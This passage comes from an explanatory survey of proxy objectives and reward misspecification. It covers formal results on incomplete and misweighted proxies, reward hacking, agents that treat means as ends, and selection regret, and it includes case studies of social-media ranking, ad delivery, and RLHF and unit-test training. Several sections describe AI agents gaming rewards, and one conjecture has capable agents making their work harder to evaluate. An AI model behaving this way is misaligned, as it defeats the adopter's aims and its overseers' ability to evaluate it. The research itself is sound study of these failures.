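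Neth also distinguishes ideal proxy loss, which compares the final state with the best possible one, from actual proxy loss, which compares it with the starting state. With a minimum of three hours of writing, the ideal loss is 0.17 and the actual loss is −0.27, a gain over the starting state. If measuring writing as well would reduce the school's utility by more than 0.17, the school should keep the incomplete proxy.

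The first theorem also covers proxies that are only correlated with what the adopter wants, because its proof doesn't require true utility to rise with the attributes in the proxy. For example, a university may care only about discoveries but count papers, because the departments that discover the most have usually published the most. Under enough pressure to publish, researchers will take time away from making discoveries to split their results into more papers, and the correlation will disappear.

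Neth's results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, describe only the long run. Outside events may also stop an agent from reducing an omitted attribute to its minimum, though Neth thinks relying on this would be unwise.

### Naming everything but weighing it wrongly

The school might respond by adding writing to the objective. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy that includes every attribute can still be dangerous if it gets the trade-offs between them wrong.

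In the example, suppose the program maximises 9·ln(s₁) + ln(s₂). It will choose nine hours of arithmetic and one of writing, the same split it would choose if it ignored writing but had to provide at least one hour of it. With a weight of 99 instead of 9, it will choose 9.9 hours of arithmetic and 0.1 of writing. Smaller errors do less harm. A weight of 3 gives a true utility of 2.93, which is still better than the starting point, and a weight of 4 leaves the school as well off as it was at the start.

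Cross and colleagues prove a general result about the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the possible states are bounded, then for any state on the frontier there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and has that state as its only maximum. A proxy can therefore include every attribute and still lead to the worst state on the frontier.

The damage from harder optimisation depends on the frontier. A restaurant might train an agent to pursue both meals served and customer satisfaction, then find that it buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction entirely. If each subject in the school had a minimum of three hours, even a badly weighted program would reach a true utility of at least 3.04, the lowest on the frontier.

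Two of the paper's other results concern developers who test how often an agent's values match human ones. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees on the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so it will cause the crash if it optimises fully. If people regard no state as perfect, there is always a set of values that differs from theirs on only one state and still leads to catastrophe. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so an agent could agree with people on 99.9 per cent of them and still aim for the worst.

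The other result covers worlds that vary continuously. A developer can require the agent's values to be within any chosen distance of human values, with any probability short of certainty, and some set of values will still pass the test and lead to the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues construct such a set by taking human values and adding a spike at the worst state, narrow enough that the test will rarely detect it.

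They admit that this construction is not particularly natural, and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. To estimate how likely such proxies are, researchers would need to know which values training tends to produce. The results show that agreement on a sample of cases, however large, can't by itself guarantee that an agent is safe to optimise without limit.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

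An objective can also go wrong by including something that the adopter values only as a means. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses chess as an example where the ends are clear. A win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and every other position earns 0. Players protect their queens only because it helps them win. If a program earned a point for every move on which it still had its queen, it might score higher by prolonging the game than by winning it.

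Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how little error this takes. The states are an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. When the agent tries to leave the ordinary state, it reaches the means with a small probability ε. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which returns it to the ordinary state.

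Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about a hundred steps at a time in the ordinary state, but earns an average of 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the means +1 instead of −1. Under this function, staying there earns 1 per step and always moving on earns 0.99. An agent that optimises it will therefore stay at the means and get the worst possible result, because of an error of 2 when the goal is worth 100.

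The paper's first theorem generalises this. A state's value is the future reward an agent can expect to earn from it, compared with the average. A reward function conflates reward and value when it is a weighted mixture of the two, possibly rescaled or shifted by a constant. However small the weight on value, the agent will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. But if M and ε are fixed first, a small enough weight would leave the best policy unchanged.

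Human feedback can easily introduce this error. Developers often learn a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which is better. The usual method assumes that people judge only the rewards earned within each clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen next, so they prefer a clip that ends close to the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the states' values instead of their rewards. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, the agent then stays at the means whenever M is above about 1.01.

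Potential-based bonuses reward progress without changing the ranking of policies. The learned reward here is different because it rewards the agent for a state's value on every step the agent spends in that state.

Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained with a learned reward function stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A patient may start by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then work up to longer periods. If each short success earns reward, the therapist can keep earning it by never moving the patient on to longer periods, whereas curing the patient would stop the reward.

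In all these cases, the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat the means without limit. Without this combination, the same error may do little harm. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

### Choosing the option that looks best

Optimisation can also do harm by selecting for errors that would otherwise not matter. Suppose a charity is choosing between three projects. Project A is worth 10 but is estimated at 9. Project B is worth 8 and is estimated correctly. Project C is worth only 2 but is estimated at 12. The charity will choose C, which is worth 8 less than A.

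Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on this loss, which they call regret. Let f(x) be the true value of an option and g(x) its proxy value. If x* is the truly best option and x̂ is the one with the highest proxy value, then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min{[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]} + max{g(x) − f(x)}

where the minimum and maximum each cover all the options. The minimum is small if at least one good option has a proxy value that is not much too low. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any option. For the charity, the minimum is −2 (from project C) and the maximum is 10, so the limit is 8, exactly what the charity loses.

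Underestimates and overestimates therefore have different effects. Underrating project A would have done no harm if the estimate for C had been correct, because A would still have come first. But one large overestimate can lead to a bad choice even if all the other estimates are accurate.

Omitted payoffs can cause either error. If the proxy leaves out a harm, it overrates the options that cause that harm, and one such option may be enough to mislead the agent. If the proxy leaves out only benefits, the agent will choose badly only if every one of the best options is underrated. In the bail example, leaving out the value of releasing type C defendants changed which group ranked best, because the group that was actually best to release included them.

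A wider search is more likely to turn up large overestimates. Suppose many options are equally good, and the estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 options will be overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. This overrating is harmless while the options really are equally good, but it does serious harm if many of them are bad.

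Buckman and colleagues think this is common when developers train an agent on a fixed set of past data. There are usually many bad policies and few good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. Even unlimited records of a nearly perfect policy won't show which untried policies are terrible. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will probably overrate several bad policies and choose one of them. Prediction error alone can cause this, even if the reward function omits nothing. The formula gives only an upper limit, so an agent that greatly overestimates some option may still choose well.

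### Is this failure inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", and claim that this holds whatever training method or evaluation system developers use. They use the term broadly, to include neglecting whatever the evaluation doesn't measure.

Their main result assumes that task quality has N dimensions, that the evaluation covers only K of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. The adopter gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it gave each measured dimension a weight of λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ and each unmeasured one a weight of (1 − λ)·wᵢ, where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the adopter's real aims, drives its behaviour. Under these assumptions, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension,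 and the adopter always gets less than the best possible result.

The proof does not show that the loss is large. Suppose the school weights both subjects equally, the value of each is the square root of its hours, and the evaluation gives arithmetic the same weight as the school does. If λ is 0.5, the agent will spend eight hours on arithmetic and two on writing, and the school will lose about 5 per cent of the best possible value. If λ is 0.1, the split will be about 5.5 to 4.5, and the loss will be 0.14 per cent.

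The formula for the agent's weights also assumes more than the axioms Wang and Huang present as undeniable. They assume only that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, and they don't restrict how it combines the dimensions of quality. A single score could in principle add up every dimension with the adopter's own weights. An agent that maximised this score would do exactly what the adopter wanted, even though K would be 1. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score loses most of the information about quality. It does, but the agent doesn't need that information if the score ranks its options correctly. The practical obstacle is measurement rather than the number of dimensions, because nobody knows how to produce such a score for most tasks.

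They also accept that effort spent on measured qualities can improve unmeasured ones, for example when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They say this would reduce the distortion but not remove it unless the measured and unmeasured qualities went together perfectly.

A second result concerns agents that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce at least 5,050. A team that writes five checks for each tool could cover 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only 10 per cent with 100 tools. This is a good reason to expect evaluations of such agents to miss more as they gain tools.

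Wang and Huang then say the distortion will grow without limit, but this doesn't follow from their model if the weight on each measured dimension stays the same. With equal weights, square-root values and λ at 0.5, the loss is 5.1 per cent when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, 3.5 per cent when it covers a tenth, and 0.5 per cent when it covers a hundredth. The loss falls because the adopter's own weights guide nearly all of the agent's effort when the evaluation covers almost nothing. The loss would grow if the evaluation put increasing weight on the few dimensions it covered, or if λ rose.

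They also conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent might gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better. Greater capability could then leave the adopter worse off. Their argument for this is incomplete, and they say that testing it would require sufficiently capable systems.

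## Feeds and advertising systems that optimise clicks, time or cost

Social media companies run real versions of the content feed that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled, and researchers have measured some of the payoffs these feeds leave out. A feed is the list of posts or videos that a user sees on opening a platform such as Facebook, YouTube or Twitter (now X). Far more is available than anyone could look at, so a ranking system determines what appears at the top. The adopter of this system is the company, not its users. If a feed makes users miserable, their misery is an omitted payoff when the company wants or needs them to be happy, and an externality otherwise.

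### How a ranking system works

Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the things a user does to a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting or lingering on it. The system works in a loop:

1. For each post the user might see, models predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions.
2. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
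3. It sorts the posts by this score and shows the highest first.
4. It records what the user does.
5. Developers retrain the models on the new records.

The score in the second step has the form

w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(comment) + w₃·P(share) + …

Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a comment, while a political argument has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a comment. If a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 5, the photo scores 0.40 and the argument 0.35. If a comment counts for 30, the photo scores 0.90 and the argument 1.85. The argument ranks higher whenever a comment counts for more than 6.25 likes, so someone at the company has to decide whether a comment is worth that much.

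The company's aims enter mainly through these weights, which are the lowest of four levels of objective. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes these levels, drawing on a workshop of 18 experts, most of them from platforms. The first level is what the company as a whole wants, which may be revenue or daily users. The second is its teams' goals for the next six to twelve months. The third is the results of the tests, usually one or two weeks long, that a team runs before launching a change. A benefit that takes a year to appear can matter a great deal to the company but not show up in a two-week test.

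Finding the weights that would keep the most users in the long run is also a hard statistical problem. It would take many large, long experiments, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations. Platforms have more data from ordinary use, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that are difficult to correct for.

More information is lost when the system records what people do. People tend to click on whatever is near the top of a list, even when something better is further down. Search engines had to correct for this "position bias" after eye-tracking studies revealed it. A system that doesn't correct for it will treat clicks caused by its own earlier rankings as evidence of what people like. Many things that a company might care about, such as whether a user was glad the next morning to have watched a video, leave no record.

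### Predicting behaviour when the aim is a state of mind

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues explain why better records of behaviour would not close this gap. They imagine a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, which he controls by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that he finishes every bag and gradually replaces the small bags with large ones. He then eats far more Doritos than he wants to, because the pantry has learned only what he will eat. The manufacturer has no conflict of interest and wants to satisfy his preferences, since it sells the pantry as an ordinary appliance and benefits only if he likes it enough to buy another or recommend it.

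They call this an inversion problem because the goal is a mental state that the data don't record, so the developer has to work backwards to it from behaviour. A submarine's sonar also works backwards, from the return times of sound waves to distances, but its engineers can rely on the physics of sound in water. A feed's developers would need an equally explicit theory of how liking something leads to clicking on it. Without one, more data would improve the prediction of clicks but not the developers' understanding of what users like.

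People's clicks differ from their preferences largely because people act on impulse. The paper's main evidence is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which compared two of the platform's algorithms. One ranks posts from a user's friends in the feed, and people respond to these quickly. The other suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. The feed ranked posts from friends of a different race lower, even after the researchers accounted for how interested the user was in the content. Users said they wanted to see posts from both groups of friends equally. A second audit in India found the same pattern between Hindu and Muslim friends. The friend suggestions did not show this bias, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure appeared to increase it.

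Some systems already balance several goals, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that such methods need each goal to be in the data. A navigation app can trade journey time against fuel because it can measure fuel. Engineers can't add a term for satisfaction to a feed's score until somebody finds a way to estimate it.

Asking people what they want is one way to estimate it, but their answers can be unreliable too. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because people may tell a researcher what they think she wants to hear. A user who says he wants documentaries but watches football may be failing to live up to his wishes, or he may be flattering himself. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate answer as closer to the truth, but admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

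### When more engagement means less value

A companion paper turns the argument into a formal model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, assume that a platform sincerely wants to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's benefit as real. Four quantities describe a session:

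- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self still wants more.
- W is the value of doing something else for the same length of time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The paper calls this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user gets nothing more from the content but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. So

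average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

If the second quantity is negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform altogether.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without changing anything else.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Average items per session | Average value to the user |
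|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Beyond the last row, the user quits. The platform would see sessions get steadily longer and then stop. Suppose instead that the platform leaves p at 0 and raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 by improving the content so that people stay interested for longer. Sessions again average 10 items, but the value to the user is 10 instead of 0. A platform that looks only at session length can't tell the two changes apart.

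Moreish content can be good for the user, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the user's benefit increases from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, then falls, reaching zero when sessions average about 14.5 items. Up to the turning point, longer sessions are a sign of happier users.

The paper's Theorem 4.1 gives the general condition. If the content that maximises engagement is strictly more engaging than the best available content for the user, and strictly worse for them, then it must be more moreish, or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose a viewer wants to fix a tap. A short set of instructional videos with a v of 3 and a q of 0.5 takes two items on average and is worth 4 to the viewer. A padded set with a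 v of 1.5 and a q of 0.8 takes five items on average and is worth 2.5, so the viewer can watch all of it deliberately and still be worse off.

A second theorem limits the user's loss when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If p never exceeds 0.05, v is always within 0.1 of 2, and the best sessions average five items, the user loses at most about 1.1 when the system maximises engagement. Nearly all of that limit comes from the variation in value, because slightly worse content gives the user less value on every item.

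The model also suggests a test, in which a platform would survey users after sessions of different lengths. If p is greater than q, users' average benefit must eventually fall as sessions get longer, and if q is greater, it must eventually rise. Asking users how much time they had meant to spend would give a more direct estimate of p, but that estimate would be a poor target to minimise, because people who never open the app regret no time on it.

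These results assume that users know what to expect from a session and stay away if it isn't worth it. The model also leaves out habit, where using a platform today makes a person want it more tomorrow. But it shows that the failure doesn't require a greedy company. Someone who installed a browser extension to rearrange her own feed would have the same problem if the extension learned only from her clicks. She would be the adopter, and her satisfaction would be the omitted payoff.

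### What Twitter's ranking selected

Testing this on a real platform requires a record of what people say they want as well as what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected such a record from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension gathered the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that the person couldn't see them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these posts, in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

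The comparison with recent posts separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's own choices about whom to follow. Differences below are measured in standard deviations of the results for the most recent posts.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
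| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Overall, Twitter's ranking therefore did slightly better than no ranking at showing users the posts they said they wanted, but it did worse for political posts. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The extra time can't have come mainly from showing people political posts they were glad to see.

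The researchers next simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest. Users necessarily rated these ten at least as highly as any other ten, because the researchers had chosen them by rating. The new feed also differed from Twitter's ranking in ways this selection did not guarantee. Its posts were happier, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

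But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. So a company that wanted its users to enjoy the feed and also hear from their opponents would have done better on the first aim and worse on the second. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile post, they greatly reduced hostility without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

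In the Facebook audit, by contrast, stated preferences favoured friends of another race or religion more than the feed did. People may avoid political opponents deliberately, even if they overlook friends of another race by accident.

The simulation is limited by its pool of about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A larger pool might have included polite posts from the other side that a user would welcome. The study also could not measure how much time people would have spent on the alternative feed, and a drop in that time is probably the drawback Twitter would have cared about most. A preprint of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), reports that on average 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds, so the differences come from the remaining posts, roughly three-quarters of each feed. The participants were younger and more often Democrats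 than Twitter users in general.

It is hard to tell from this evidence whether Twitter left a payoff of its own out of the measure it optimised. It did if it wanted users to value what they saw, or if unwelcome political posts eventually drove them away. Any wider damage to relations between the parties was an externality unless Twitter cared about it.

### Replies and values on X

A later audit examined which actions might cause such a gap. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and personal security. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

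The posts available from the accounts people followed tended to express those people's own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones that X's ranking promoted tended to run counter to people's values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

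The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but X's published weight for a predicted reply was up to 27 times its weight for a predicted like. If a user argues with posts that offend her, the ranking may therefore show her more of them.

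This fits the earlier example in which a large weight on comments moved the political argument above the photo. It is only a possible explanation, because the engagement records cover 961 actions by 149 people and the researchers did not test the effect of changing the weights. A post that conflicts with someone's values also isn't necessarily unwelcome, since a person who cares deeply about kindness may want to read about cruelty.

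### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

Facebook changed its weights, and leaked company documents show some of what followed. In late 2017, its users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes internal plans from that December to rebuild the feed around a new measure, "meaningful social interactions". When Facebook announced the measure in January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would help to prioritise personal connection.

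The company had already begun to favour emotional responses. Users could react to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" instead of a plain like, and from 2017 the ranking counted each of these as five likes, as Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so the post must have made a greater impression. The 2018 system added a larger gap, which *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* sets out from reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*:

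| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on the relationship between the people involved. But the points did not reflect what a reaction or comment meant, so a furious reply from a stranger and a long message of sympathy could both count as meaningful.

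One employee wrote early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. Nieman Lab cites a separate report from that year, which found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns.

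Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the system, saying that the company had tested several versions before launch and done significant research, according to a news report circulated by Canal Meio, a Brazilian newsletter. The documents can't show how much of the bad content people saw because of the weights. Angry posts may well have contained more misinformation regardless of the ranking, and the public evidence does not include a randomised comparison of the whole 2018 change with the system it replaced.

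Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of the newspaper's account. If Facebook could remove the weight without reducing engagement, then the extra weight had been a mistake even for a company that cared only about engagement. In 2021, Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

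The omitted payoff depends on what Facebook really wanted. If it wanted personal connection, as Zuckerberg said, the points left out most of what makes an interaction personal. If it mainly wanted to stop the fall in activity, the misinformation was largely an externality, at least until it put off users, advertisers or regulators.

### When the platform's own long-run interest goes missing

The measure a feed optimises can also leave out the company's commercial interests. Cunningham and colleagues collected cases in which a platform gave up some immediate engagement, or sought more of it, and then tracked the results over time. In the last case below, Facebook removed some ranking terms that demote low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a randomly chosen group of users.

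| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fall | More users stay |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovers within three months, then rises |
| Facebook removes quality terms | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

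In each case, a company that relied on the early result would have made the wrong choice. These are the clearest examples of omitted payoffs in feeds, because the companies clearly wanted their users to stay. The engagement model includes a similar case, in which a user's sessions get longer and longer before the user leaves.

Engagement still reveals a good deal about what keeps people coming back. When researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. The chronological feeds also contained more content from untrustworthy sources (70 per cent more on Facebook), because the normal ranking included quality terms as well as predicted engagement. A company that abandons ranking because engagement is a flawed measure may lose some of the things it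 wants that the ranking already captured.

### Rankings that use what people say

Many platforms now try to include stated preferences directly. They ask a small random sample of users about a post, such as whether it was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the surveys can help retain users. But one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that the predictions explained about 4 per cent of the variation. Predictions were also more accurate for some subjects and users than for others. A score built on them therefore still mostly measures engagement.

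Two recent experiments changed what people saw on a working platform. Piccardi and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, moved posts that were highly hostile towards political opponents down users' Twitter feeds, and people liked and shared posts as much as before. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement ranking with a chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" ranking. The diversified extremity ranking demoted people who post exceptionally often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. They found that this ranking reduced exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform.

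Both experiments suggest that a platform can remove some hostile content without losing much. In both, the researchers decided in advance which content was harmful, rather than ranking posts by what each user had asked for. Their judgement happened to agree with what many users in the Twitter audit said they disliked. A ranking based on each user's answers could produce different results, particularly if it removed posts by political opponents along with the abuse.

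Enjoyment is also difficult to change. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking can alter how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. If a survey shows no change in enjoyment, the ranking may have had no effect, or one too small to detect.

### An advertisement that reached fewer women

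Social media platforms get the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). The systems that deliver advertisements can also omit payoffs that matter to the adopter, who in this case is the advertiser. She sets a budget, and the platform's system spends it by bidding against other advertisers for chances to show her advertisement.

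Lambrecht and Tucker studied an advertisement for careers in science whose sponsor wanted it to reach men and women evenly. It reached fewer women than men because advertising to women cost more and the system was designed to get the most from the budget.

Suppose an advertiser has $1,000. A thousand views by men cost $10, and at most 60,000 views by men are available at that price. A thousand views by women cost $14.

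| How the system spends the budget | Views by men | Views by women | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 41,667 | 41,667 | 83,333 |
| Cheapest first | 60,000 | 28,571 | 88,571 |

Buying the cheapest views first gains about 5,200 views in total but loses about 13,100 views by women. A report that gave only the total would show a 6 per cent improvement. This can happen even if nobody at the platform is prejudiced about women and science, and even if women are as interested in the advertisement as men. Women's views cost more because other advertisers, who may be selling something unrelated, will pay more to reach them. The platform receives $1,000 either way, so it has no obvious reason to prefer the uneven result.

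The omitted payoff is the advertiser's own, since she wanted to reach men and women evenly and the system counted only views and cost. If she had only wanted as many readers as possible, the system would have served her well, and the harm to the women who missed the advertisement would have been an externality.

Giving views by women a higher weight would not get her an even audience. The system would still buy the men's views first at any weight below 1.4, the ratio of the two prices, and would spend the whole $1,000 on women at any weight above that, as long as enough of them were online. She would have to set the shares directly, for example by running two campaigns with separate budgets, if the law and the platform let her divide a careers advertisement by sex.

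## Language models trained on approval or test scores

A language model writes its own answers, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that people have written. Training the model on an incomplete reward can therefore change the content itself.

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of human writing. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls the resulting model capable but undirected, because it reflects patterns in the data rather than its users' aims. Developers then train the model further on a reward, which commonly comes from human approval or automatic checks. These two sources tend to leave out different parts of what the adopter wants.

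### Training from human feedback

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people say which answer in each pair they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It can then score any answer.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.
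4. The procedure subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from the version it started as. Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times.

In step 2, developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. The reward model learns the rewards that best fit the recorded choices.

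Steps 3 and 4 together maximise

average reward − λ × drift

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the trained model gives, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely that answer has become, and then averages over answers. If the starting model gave an answer 2 per cent of the time and the trained model always gives it, the drift is ln(50), or about 3.9. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, and its scores are less reliable for unfamiliar ones.

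Approval tends to leave out whatever the person comparing the answers can't see at the time. She may choose the clearer of two pieces of medical advice without knowing which would have worked. Her choice is also weak evidence of how the advice affects people other than the user, or how the user will feel about it in a year. Some of this is label bias, since she may want accuracy but miss an error. The rest is an omitted payoff, because nobody asked her about it.

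The reward also combines several qualities into one number, and different adopters may want them combined differently. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for caution, and another scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for caution. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on caution, the first answer scores higher, at 0.82 against 0.66. A hospital that used weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would prefer the second, at 0.81 against 0.62. Gans proves that if two sets of weights have different best answers and the drift penalty is weak enough, a model trained on one set does worse on the other than a system that picks the best available answer for that other set. An omitted payoff is the extreme case, where the training weight is zero.

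### Training on automatic checks

When a computer can check an answer, developers don't need a reward model. For example, a company that wants a model to write software can collect programming tasks with unit tests, which are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The model makes several attempts at each task. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. Developers can do the same with mathematics problems whose final answers they know.

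Training on test scores avoids some weaknesses of human approval, because a confident tone doesn't help code pass a test. But tests cover only some inputs. If the code passes them all but fails on 29 February, the company has mismeasured correctness, which it was trying to measure. If nobody wrote a test for security or clarity, those are omitted payoffs, and code that always works could still expose customers' passwords or be impossible for colleagues to follow. Xu's result on tied actions implies that giving a reward of 1 to both a clear program and a tangled one doesn't steer training towards the clear one.

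### Dividing the reward into true and spurious parts

Gans models an imperfect reward as a mixture:

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

Here q is the true probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, such as length or flattery, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Because q = r + (1 − α)·(q − s), this fits the earlier division into training reward, r, and missing reward, (1 − α)·(q − s). The missing reward is negative when an answer's spurious score is higher than its true quality.

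In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and the model has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability (q) | Spurious score (s) | Training reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer 3 is the worst of the three but has the highest training reward. Its training reward is 0.02 higher than answer 1's, while its missing reward is 0.52 lower. A developer who sampled answers from the starting model would probably not notice a problem, because answer 3 is rare. Across the starting model's answers, the correlation between training reward and true acceptability is about 0.88.

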